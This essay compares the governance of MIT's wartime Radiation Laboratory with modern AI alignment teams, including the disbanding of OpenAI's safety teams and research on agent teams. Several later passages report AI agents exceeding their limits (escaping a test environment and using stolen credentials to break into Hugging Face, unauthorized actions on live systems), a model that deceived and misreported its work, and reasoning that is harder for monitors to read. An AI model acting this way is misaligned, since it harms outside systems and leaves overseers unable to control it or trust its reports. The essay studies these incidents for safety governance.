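As the laboratory grew, other employees came to outnumber its scientists and engineers by more than two to one, and it added administrative divisions to its technical ones. More people could now delay a purchase or ask for a form. Someone suggested that the laboratory was too large to work efficiently and that other universities should take over parts of it. According to Guerlac, NDRC refused because a split would make the laboratory less efficient and complicate security and coordination. Guerlac thought this reasoning did not necessarily apply to some basic research, which other places could have done more easily.

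Scientists still held nearly all the senior posts. DuBridge said in his 1986 AIP interview with Aaserud that practically all the group leaders and division heads were physicists, and Guerlac called the laboratory "a physicist's world". If administrative control grew, it was therefore more likely to do so through budgets, personnel rules, production schedules and military demands than through a change of leaders.

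The dates of the large projects do not show an obvious slowdown. Cadillac, the airborne warning system, took thirteen months from request to first production system, while the earlier gun-laying radar took ten months to go from a demonstration to an order. But Cadillac was the laboratory's largest project, so its speed may reflect its priority more than how easily ordinary projects got decisions by then.

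### What other causes would predict

Baxter, OSRD's official historian, put "highly flexible and effective administration" first among the reasons for the laboratory's performance, ahead of basic research, better components and close work with the services and the British. In 1946 DuBridge spread the credit more widely, to include British laboratories, the Army's and Navy's own laboratories, and American industry. Neither man tried to separate the effect of management from the other causes. One way to separate them is to work out what evidence we would expect to find if each were the main cause.

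DuBridge told Aaserud that the British magnetron was the secret of the laboratory's initial success. If he was right, able people should have failed without a magnetron, and groups that had one should have succeeded under various kinds of management. The US Army's earlier work offers some evidence for the first prediction. In the 1930s Major William Blair of the Signal Corps had his laboratory concentrate on microwaves because he understood that accurate gunfire needed narrow beams. With the tubes then available, his researchers could detect ships at 3,000 feet and vehicles at only 250 feet, and by 1936 they had given up. In 1940 the best American source of ten-centimeter waves produced about one watt, while the British magnetron produced about 15,000.

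No committee could have made up for a difference that large. The British also helped decide what to do with the magnetron. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they and the Microwave Committee laid out the basic program in three weeks, so DuBridge's staff could start building without first debating what to build. But someone still had to organize the work. DuBridge recalled that the Army's and Navy's laboratories were free to move into microwaves after 1940 but mostly stayed with the longer waves they knew.

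The laboratory was already fast when funds were tight, which suggests that money was not the main cause. The rooftop radar and the demonstration of automatic tracking both came in the fiscal year 1940–41, when the laboratory needed private guarantees to pay its staff. OSRD and its predecessor spent $6.2 million on all their research that year, $39.6 million in the next and $142.5 million in the one after that. Money explains the later expansion much better, including the hand-built sets and the hundreds of people who helped crews in the field. Funding also could not guarantee timely results. OSRD's malaria program supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals, but the most important new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the war, and soldiers took atabrine, which companies had sold before the war began.

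A shared enemy certainly made people work harder, and it gave them a reason to accept decisions they disliked. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, wrote that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." But the laboratory detected its first radar echoes eleven months before Pearl Harbor, when DuBridge still half expected it to close in 1942. He sold his house in Rochester only after the attack. The early timing does not rule out the enemy as a cause, because many of the physicists already feared a German victory. But Germany's scientists were also at war, and their radar program had serious coordination problems.

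The supply of physicists is the hardest cause to separate from governance. By October 1941 OSRD's research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists, as listed in a standard directory of scientists. Many of them came to the Rad Lab through people they knew. Robert Bacher decided to join after visiting around Christmas 1940, and Gerald Tape told Nebeker that he came from Cornell through Bacher. Moose followed his professor from Berkeley. People like these could settle many questions by walking down a corridor, and they cared what their friends thought of their work. DuBridge's light management may have worked because of the people he managed. If that was the main reason, the same people should have done well in other laboratories, and many of them did at Los Alamos.

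### What Los Alamos had in common with the Rad Lab

Los Alamos ended up with committees much like the Rad Lab's, although its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was slow to draw up any structure. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* describes how John Manley, a physicist helping Oppenheimer plan the laboratory, asked for an organization chart for months. When Manley walked into the office in January 1943, Oppenheimer practically threw one at him. Oppenheimer was planning for about 100 physicists. That spring a review committee recommended adding work on ordnance and plutonium, as well as an associate director who could stand in for Oppenheimer.

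Oppenheimer set up a governing board of division leaders and administrative heads to advise him, but it gradually began to make policy. A separate coordinating council let group leaders exchange information and opinions. Hans Bethe suggested a weekly technical meeting for the staff. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the bomb project, thought the meeting was a serious security risk. He allowed it for the sake of morale, on condition that nobody discussed other laboratories or production schedules.

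The resemblance between Los Alamos and the Rad Lab is weaker evidence than it looks. Bacher, Edwin McMillan and Kenneth Bainbridge had all worked at the Rad Lab and could have brought its habits to Los Alamos, where Bacher led the experimental physics division and the other two led groups in ordnance. Both laboratories also had ample money, the same enemy and many exceptional physicists, so comparing them cannot show which of their shared features made them succeed.

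The differences between Los Alamos and the Rad Lab are more useful, because they show what a successful laboratory could do without. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943 over Groves's policy of keeping each part of the bomb project from knowing what the others were doing, and Seidel reports that Oppenheimer never managed to replace him. Los Alamos therefore had no lasting counterpart to Wheeler Loomis. It also worked under much closer military control than the Rad Lab. A large wartime laboratory could therefore succeed without a strong deputy or independence from the Army, though both may still have saved time.

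Scientists administered themselves at Los Alamos too. David Hawkins, a philosopher who became Oppenheimer's administrative officer, thought that this policy made the laboratory more united but its administration less efficient. The policy was partly a necessity, since hardly anyone had managed research on that scale. The Rad Lab avoided some of the inefficiency because MIT already had people who could run buildings and keep accounts, whereas Los Alamos was a new settlement on a remote mesa.

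### The British and German programs

Britain's Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE) comes closer to a test of how much the Rad Lab's independence mattered. DuBridge told Aaserud that the British had organized TRE much like the Rad Lab and staffed it mostly with university physicists, but employed them as civil servants. TRE produced excellent radar. When engineers combined two night-fighter sets in 1941, TRE's had the better receiver. Civil service rules may have annoyed people at TRE, but they did not prevent good or timely work.

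TRE was also known for its open Sunday meetings, where officers, officials and scientists discussed problems together regardless of rank. The Rad Lab's evening talks by officers served some of the same purpose. At such meetings, senior officials could hear a junior scientist's objection directly, and anyone with the authority to act on it could do so without waiting for a report. Both laboratories brought the users and designers of radar into the same room, and this habit is more likely to be a real cause of fast decisions than a particular arrangement of divisions.

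The arrangement of divisions seems to have mattered less. Taffy Bowen drew on TRE's experience for his plan of independent units, which DuBridge only half accepted. If TRE did well with a similar arrangement, the Rad Lab's mixed structure was one of several workable choices. But the two laboratories constantly traded people and ideas, which weakens the comparison. For example, according to ETHW, H. Guyford Stever was the Rad Lab's liaison officer in London, where he exchanged research with British radar scientists.

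Germany, the best-known contrast, was about a year ahead of America in radar before the war, in the historian Louis Brown's judgment. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the US Defense Department, attributes Germany's later trouble to too many competing agencies that communicated badly, and much of Britain's success to central direction and funding. This is compatible with Bush's praise for extreme decentralization, because the two claims concern different levels. The Americans had one main microwave laboratory with a single budget, and let its groups choose their own methods. Germany had competition at the top, where two teams could do the same work without knowing it. But the Germans also did not start with the British magnetron, so their organization does not explain all of their trouble.

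### Research on flat and hierarchical teams

Modern studies can compare far more teams than historians of wartime laboratories can, but they measure something narrower than governance. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 statements in which scientists reported who did what on their papers. It counted people as leaders if they had, for example, conceived, designed, supervised or written the work, and as supporters if they had mainly collected data, run analyses or commented. It then divided the number of leaders by the number of authors, so a paper with four leaders among ten authors scores 0.4.

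Most papers have no such statements, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16,397,750 papers. Flat teams, those with high ratios, were more likely to combine ideas in unusual ways, while hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas. Papers by hierarchical teams received more citations in the first ten years, but those by flat teams had more influence after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, and supporters published more in flat ones. These patterns remained when the researchers compared the same person in different teams and controlled for team size and career age. *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022) describes these regressions in more detail and reports the same result after also controlling for research funding.

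Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the causes remain unclear. A scientist with a bold idea may gather a few equals, while one with a large, routine task may hire assistants. The type of work would then explain both the team's structure and its results. The estimates are also rough. The predicted and actual ratios had a correlation of 0.66, so the model captured a little under half of the variation. Local custom may matter as well. *Not Just Large* (2026), which applies the same ratio, found that hierarchical teams dominate scientific production in East Asia.

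Even if the link is causal, it does not clearly favor DuBridge's methods. The average paper in the large sample had 4.8 authors, and the ratio measures who shaped a paper, which is different from having the authority to move forty engineers to another project. The Rad Lab also wanted usable equipment soon more than it wanted ideas that would be influential in twenty years. Gross and Sampat describe its work as a series of improvements to a technology whose basic science was already fairly advanced. By Xu and colleagues' measures, hierarchical teams tend to produce that kind of work. Flat teams look better suited to inventing new uses, such as Luis Alvarez's idea of landing aircraft by radar. The findings fit a laboratory that gave its inventors freedom and its production projects a clear leader, but they would fit many other laboratories too.

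### Research on OSRD's effects

In *America, Jump-started*, the economists Gross and Sampat (2020) compared data on all the inventions OSRD funded with later patenting. They found that the funding helped create clusters of technology companies and jobs around the country, with effects lasting until at least the 1970s. The data cover more than 2,200 contracts, 7,900 inventions and over 3,100 patents, according to ITIF (2023), a technology policy institute.

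The patent evidence is good evidence that OSRD's spending changed American technology, but poor evidence about DuBridge's management. Patent counts measure inventions, not how soon a squadron received a working radar, and a useful decision to drop a project produces no patent. MIT alone received 23 percent of OSRD's research spending, so a strong effect around Boston could come from the money, the concentration of talent or the management. Separating these causes would require comparing several laboratories with similar money and staff but different rules for making decisions, and OSRD never set up such an experiment.

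In their 2022 study, Gross and Sampat warn that participants in OSRD wrote much of its history and had their own policy aims, and they doubt that OSRD's methods would suit every modern problem. They do think that being a new agency, with clear lines of command and little red tape, helped OSRD act quickly. The Rad Lab was also new, so it had no old projects to protect, and many of its leaders expected to return to their universities.

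### A comparison inside the laboratory

The radar for aiming an aircraft's guns is a closer comparison for the gun-laying truck. The truck became a standard Army weapon, while crews almost never used the airborne system in combat. The same laboratory worked on both, with the magnetron, the same enemy and the same pool of physicists, so those factors cannot easily explain the difference. But NDRC had split the airborne system between its radar and fire-control divisions. According to Gross and Sampat, these divisions fought over several projects that combined their subjects. They settled at least one dispute with a joint venture, and Bush had to settle another by decree.

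A split did not always cause failure. The truck also needed a gun director from Bell Laboratories, but Bell and the Rad Lab stayed in close contact and could test their machines together on the ground. The airborne radar had to fit into a crowded aircraft, and it also suffered from an overambitious design and changing air tactics. Poor governance was therefore one of several reasons it failed, even in a comparison that rules out most of the other explanations.

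We can make a rough guess at how slower decisions would have affected the gun-laying radar. Suppose an outside body had taken a month to approve each of four steps: the truck, the antenna mount, the first trials and the formal trials. The Army would have placed its order in August 1942. If the factories had still taken as long as they did, the first sets would have reached the field around the middle of 1944. V-1 flying bombs began to fall on London that June, and this radar helped British and American gunners shoot them down.

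## Who decides in alignment organizations today

Most alignment researchers work for an AI company, a government institute, a university or a nonprofit. Their employers control much of what they need, above all the computing capacity, or compute, to train and test AI models. In a company, the alignment team competes for compute with colleagues who build products. The company's leaders decide how much the team gets and whether its findings can stop a release.

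### Companies, institutes and nonprofits

Anthropic's Alignment team helps build and test the company's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. It also works out what character Claude should have and checks how it behaves in a wide range of circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, and METR, an independent nonprofit, test models that companies have built.

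| Organization | Source of money | Who allocates people and compute | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company team, such as Anthropic's Alignment team | The company's investors and customers | Company leaders, then team leaders | Direct |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Ministers set the budget and the institute's leaders divide it | By agreement with companies |
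| Nonprofit, such as METR | Mostly donors | Its own leaders | By agreement with companies |

Outside testers can choose their own staff and draw their own conclusions, but they need the companies' cooperation. In the summer of 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards against hacking switched off and deliberately gave it internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorized actions on live systems. The institute reported this on 4 August, as Anthropic recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so it was free to publish a result that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate a serious incident at OpenAI that summer, and Anthropic was planning to have METR review Anthropic's incidents. Neither METR nor the institute is a regulator, so neither could have ordered a company to stop.

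Size is harder to compare, because AI companies seldom publish how many people or how much compute they give to alignment. Any count would also depend on what is considered alignment work, just as counts of the Rad Lab depended on who was considered staff. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, for example, do alignment work but are on a separate team. The UK institute also studies threats such as hacking, not all of which are alignment problems.

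A team inside a company can probably grow the fastest, since the company can give it engineers and compute without asking a minister or a donor. But the company can also take them back. OpenAI has twice broken up a prominent safety team in just over two years.

### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under two of its leading researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how humans could keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its existing computing resources to this work and hoped to succeed within four years.

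The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023 and excluded anything it bought later. If the company's total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been a tenth of the total in 2024 and a fortieth in 2026. The team could have received everything in the pledge while its share of the company's compute shrank.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do crucial research. He thought the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. According to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024), his disagreements with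 the company had reached a breaking point.

Leike had just resigned and was giving one side of the story. But as the team's co-leader, he was in a good position to know when it ran short of computing power, even if his complaint doesn't establish how much of the promised fifth it received. OpenAI's leaders also had limited money and computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was prepared to spend billions of dollars a year on developing advanced AI, but had to keep finding investors to pay for it. A processor that ran a Superalignment experiment could not train or run a product at the same time.

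Leike and Sutskever were senior and well known, and they had a public promise from their employer, but none of this gave them control of the computers. When the company's priorities conflicted with the team's needs, they could argue or leave.

In the second breakup, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI split up its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which relies on a Financial Times report, says OpenAI gave this work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and other risks. The Next Web later added a note about disputed points in its article, but the note confirms this arrangement.

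Splitting up the team may not have weakened the work. A specialist on biological risk may learn about a new model sooner by sitting with the people who build it. But that specialist now has a manager with other goals, and outsiders have a harder time seeing how much total effort the company puts into catastrophic risks. The Rad Lab's group leaders argued over a similar choice, whether to keep their component specialists together.

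### A research team changes its priorities

A team can also change direction without losing its people. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model as it computes, instead of relying on what it writes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its work over the previous year.

The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Its researchers tried to break a model into parts a person could interpret, then describe how those parts together produced the model's behavior. The team now puts more effort into research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction, which may not require an account of every part.

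One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors can check this text for signs of a harmful plan, but only if the model writes the plan down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better "white-box" monitoring, which examines a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

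The team also had a growing number of real incidents to investigate. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times. The company had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for a test, and a mistake in an outside organization's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

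Records of a model's actions can show which systems it entered, but they may not show whether it believed it was still in a test or had found an excuse to carry on. Interpretability researchers are the obvious people to ask about this. Lindsey argues that investigations of a model's actions often depend on what it was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation drove its decision.

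Third, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", in Lindsey's words, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If developers could predict how far a change would spread, they would not have to wait for a new situation to find out.

The change was gradual and had mostly taken place before the post explained it. Lindsey presents it as the team's own choice, but much of the pressure came from outside. Other people at Anthropic needed help with investigations, and the company's newest models made the existing monitoring methods less dependable. It is hard to separate a free choice of research from a response to an employer's urgent problems.

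Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made much the same change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to "pragmatic interpretability". The researchers would work directly on problems that stood in the way of advanced AI going well, choose problems that suited their strengths, and measure their progress by experiment. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's change was only a reaction to its own bad summer, but researchers at the two companies read each other's work, so the decisions were not independent.

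The main risk is that short-term work will crowd out long-term work, a problem DuBridge admitted was a constant struggle at the Rad Lab. If monitoring fails within a year, a complete theory of neural networks that takes ten years will come too late to help. But if the tools of 2027 don't work on the models of 2030, researchers may wish they had spent more time on theory. Nobody can yet say which mistake would be worse, and the answer depends partly on how fast models improve.

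### OpenAI stops a release

OpenAI's most visible decision to stop a project in 2026 was to pause training of new models for two weeks after a group of its AI agents broke into another company's servers. In July OpenAI revealed that the agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and get information they needed for a task. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. During the pause, the company added more monitoring of agents and isolated its test environments better.

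OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how much caution was necessary. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work after finding that its upcoming Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delay could be expensive.

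OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it, which is earlier than a release decision. The Hugging Face break-in shows why an early check matters. The agents did their damage during testing, and one of the models involved had not been released to the public.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

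Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the company's decision in a statement quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Jain said the new model was less lazy than the old one but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond its original task without checking back for further directions.

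The cancellation disrupted OpenAI's plans, because the company had intended the model for ChatGPT and for Codex, its programming tool. The announcement also came the day before Altman spoke at the company's developer conference. A company that only wanted to look careful could have found a less disruptive way to do it, so the cancellation is good evidence that internal tests could change what OpenAI sold.

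The decision is weaker evidence that the safety staff had the final word. Jain explained it, but we don't know from that whether Jain could have made it alone or had to persuade Altman. Safety and commercial concerns also supported roughly the same decision, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A dangerous model that customers liked would be a harder test. The loss was also temporary, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

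Jain also distinguished between using a model inside the company and selling it. OpenAI wanted its development to be safe in both cases, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users. Employees may therefore keep using a model, and researchers may keep developing it, after its release is cancelled.

### Three dismissals

Eleven days after confirming the cancellation, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Both sides gave public accounts, which the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

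OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not describe the information or explain how the researchers had mishandled it.

OpenAI issued this statement after the three researchers posted a letter to its safety oversight groups about their firings and their worries about AI. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor.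 According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The two accounts differ more on motive than on events. Both sides agree that the dispute involved how information was handled, and Korbak's and Balesni's jobs required them to share some information with outsiders. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to do honest safety work, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against people it found inconvenient. To judge between these explanations, someone would need to see the policy and the messages, and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other employees.

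The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. If employees cannot tell how much they may safely disclose to METR, they are likely to disclose less, and METR's reports will be less useful even if nobody interferes with what it writes. But OpenAI has to be able to protect some secrets, because detailed information about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and a company that expects leaks may give outside evaluators less access.

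### AI agents on the staff

The leaders of an alignment organization now have to assign work to AI agents as well as to people. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. The estimate covers AI research and development in general, so the share for alignment research could be higher or lower.

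Some alignment tasks already suit agents well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct faults in another model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (flattering users by agreeing with them), and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety rules. An agent searched the research literature, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one powerful processor. It then used safety benchmark scores to look for improvements, while trying to preserve the model's general abilities.

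The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

People might have done better with several weeks instead of eight hours. But a manager usually has to compare what people and agents can do with the time and money available, and agents can try many more ideas on this kind of task. An organization is then more likely to be short of compute, or of people who can decide which problems are worth solving, than of researchers' time.

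The result also depended on having a good way to measure success. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly because agents are safer to use on them. An agent's mistakes can go unnoticed on problems where humans have to judge the answer and may judge it badly. Such problems include how to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisors, and how to find out what a model knows but does not report. An organization that gives its agents the work they do best could easily make fast progress on measurable faults and neglect these harder questions.

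Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents cooperating on software and consulting tasks could act less safely than a single agent, even though each had received alignment training. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

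The idea comes from research on people. In the 1960s, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that witnesses to an emergency were less likely to help when they thought others were present. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied how the organizations behind the space shuttle Challenger came to accept the danger that destroyed it in 1986. Dividing a task among agents can still give each one a reason to treat a warning as outside its part of the job, even though an agent doesn't fear embarrassment or annoying its manager, at least not in the human sense.

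The teams did better when the researchers named one agent as safety lead, or had a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, a written statement of what the team had to do to work safely. These methods made it clearer who had to act on a problem or what counted as one. Group chats and having the agents criticize one another's work did not reliably help. In a group chat, all the agents could know about a danger without any of them being responsible for it.

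Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Naumov and Tao, who also concluded that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility. But Naumov and Tao defined the problem differently, so their result does not predict the new findings. The experiments also tested AI agents, not mixed teams in which a few people supervise many agents. In such a team, the person nominally in charge of safety might have far more work to check than one agent leading a small group.

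## Which habits would carry over to an alignment organization

The Rad Lab's success is a reason to copy one of its habits only if four things are true:

1. The Rad Lab really had the habit.
2. The habit helped the laboratory.
3. It helped because of certain conditions there.
4. The alignment organization shares those conditions.

Small doubts about each statement compound. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each, given that the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four. A habit that fails this test may still be a good idea, but it needs a different argument.

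*Piles of piles* (2020), which compares the German and American nuclear programs, concludes that complex technical projects need effective management as well as capable scientists. In Germany, the education ministry and the Army's ordnance office each started work on uranium in 1939, and the Army didn't invite the ministry's Abraham Esau to its first conference. But a comparison of whole programs can't show whether any one of DuBridge's habits helped.

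The Rad Lab also existed only once, so nobody can see how it would have done under different rules. Hatz (2025) discusses this problem in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz still finds such comparisons useful, partly because they can show why a policy that once succeeded would not work for AI.

### Proposals based on wartime laboratories

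People who want a wartime effort on AI safety usually take the Manhattan Project as their model, although *Time* wrote in 1955 that the Rad Lab had set the pattern for the Manhattan Project. The fullest proposal is the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). It would make the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. Companies could do low-risk research freely, would need outside audits for medium-risk work, and would have to train the riskiest models in government data centers cut off from other networks. The government would also pay for models more powerful than companies could then afford, including some that might be dangerous, to learn early how they fail.

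Other proposals are closer to a large research laboratory. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) calls for a "San Francisco Project" with wartime urgency and the best minds of a generation. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* describes an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers, some hired away from the companies whose work it wants to slow down. In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, van Merwijk imagines a crash project that begins only after leading scientists have belatedly accepted the danger, but he does not argue that this is likely or desirable.

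Critics mostly object to the idea of a race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a US national project to build AI far smarter than human experts would be very dangerous and unlikely to succeed, though it grants that a single project might be easier to halt than several companies. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that competition pushes developers to put speed before safety. A Common Dreams article recalls that wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' dissent. The warnings about racing apply more strongly to the Foundation's plan, which includes building more powerful models, than to an institute that only studies alignment.

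This debate is about money, secrecy and government control. It doesn't address how a director should share authority or when a committee should leave researchers alone, so the verdicts below on the Rad Lab's seven habits are a new analysis.

### Setting aims and leaving methods alone

The Steering Committee set priorities and left designs to the groups. This habit carries over well as long as someone outside a group can check its results. The evidence that the committee worked this way, and that it helped, is fairly good. Russell O'Neal could redesign his test set without asking the committee, and the ETHW summary of Ragnar Rollefson's interview praises management that encouraged initiative.

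Los Alamos had a similar policy. According to *Oversight committee formed as Lab begins research*, a review committee set broad guidelines and Oppenheimer let his staff try several methods within them. Firing one piece of nuclear material into another seemed the most practical way to make a bomb. Seth Neddermeyer wanted to try implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material, and Oppenheimer let him go ahead despite much skepticism. The plutonium bomb eventually depended on implosion.

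At the Rad Lab, the committee members understood the research, and tests of the equipment often settled arguments. In February 1941, one telephone call about a detected aircraft ended the Microwave Committee's doubts. Alignment organizations have scientists who could sit on such a committee, but they have few tests that decisive. A model can behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and the UK's AI Security Institute warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on tomorrow's. The amount of work left is also hard to estimate. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* compares alignment with earlier technologies by the person-years of effort they took, and acknowledges large error bars.

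The contrast with radar is easy to exaggerate. Bomber crews with working H2X radar sets still missed their targets by about two miles, so detection was only part of success. Some alignment faults also have public benchmarks, which let AI agents make quick progress on ten of them.

For the faults without benchmarks, asking a second group to try to break the first group's result is a better check than asking for more numbers, and it leaves both groups free to choose their methods. Jeremy Roschelle discusses numerical targets in *The Unwritten Rules of Managing a Research Lab to Cultivate Innovation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He was an intern at PARC, Xerox's research laboratory in California, when the company wanted its researchers to meet precise targets for output. He thinks such targets lead teams to choose easy problems over ambitious ones.

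Some methods do need permission. A bad circuit at the Rad Lab usually wasted a few weeks, but an alignment experiment can harm people outside the laboratory, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 showed. One useful kind of experiment is deliberately training AI systems to behave badly, which the Foundation for American Innovation considers too risky for a private company.

### Changing priorities quickly

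An alignment organization can change its research priorities as quickly as DuBridge did, but it should decide more slowly whether to release a model. DuBridge could switch from radar for night fighters to radar for hunting submarines because both used the same components. If he had been wrong, the laboratory would have lost some months of work and could have switched back.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes AI's irreversible risks, including unaligned autonomous agents and the use of AI to make weapons, as "one-way doors". Models also spread cheaply once a developer publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

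If another week of checking has a 5 percent chance of preventing a serious mistake, the week is worthwhile when the mistake would do more than twenty times as much harm as the delay. Putting ten researchers on the wrong project for a month will rarely do that much harm. Publishing a model that helps criminals attack hospitals could easily do more, and the developer could not recall the model.

Frequent changes in research priorities can also do lasting damage if people give up on long-term work or leave. Rollefson disliked his group's switch to anti-jamming, but the group could keep working on receivers. A team can therefore change direction often only if most of its tools and knowledge stay useful. Interpretability researchers who turn from theory to monitoring can probably reuse much of their earlier work, while a group that has spent two years on one mathematical theory might have to start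 again.

### Foreseeing needs and persuading users

The Rad Lab's habit of preparing for needs its users had not yet recognized is well documented. This habit may be even more useful in alignment, because a late crash project like the one van Merwijk imagines would depend heavily on ideas researchers had already worked out.

Persuading users could be harder for an alignment organization than it was for the Radiation Laboratory. Officers wanted to win the war as much as DuBridge did, and they could watch a radar guide a destroyer through fog. DuBridge told Aaserud that scientists and officers were a little suspicious of each other at first, but that the officers stationed at the laboratory soon came to share its spirit. An alignment team could invite product engineers to work with it for a few months. These engineers would share some of its aims, but a launch date would give them a reason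 to doubt its warnings. The habit of working alongside users carries over if the team can show the engineers a fault in a model they are building.

Once colleagues agree to use a safety monitor, they may rely on it to release a system too early. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A team that has spent months persuading colleagues to use its monitor also has a motive to believe the monitor is good enough, so other people should judge whether a release can depend on it.

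### Posts fitted to people

Building posts around the strongest people suits research programs better than safety duties. We only know that the Rad Lab did this for its division heads, and we can't tell whether a fixed organization chart would have worked worse. DuBridge had seen many of the candidates at work for up to 16 months. The leaders of a team that grows tenfold in about two years will have known most of its people for much less time.

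Roschelle offers some modern support for the habit. He recalls that John Seely Brown, PARC's director, could remember the hardest problem each of his research leaders was working on and what might solve it. Roschelle thinks innovative teams form around the expertise of such leaders. He admired Brown and is describing only one director, but his recollection agrees with Guerlac's account of the Rad Lab.

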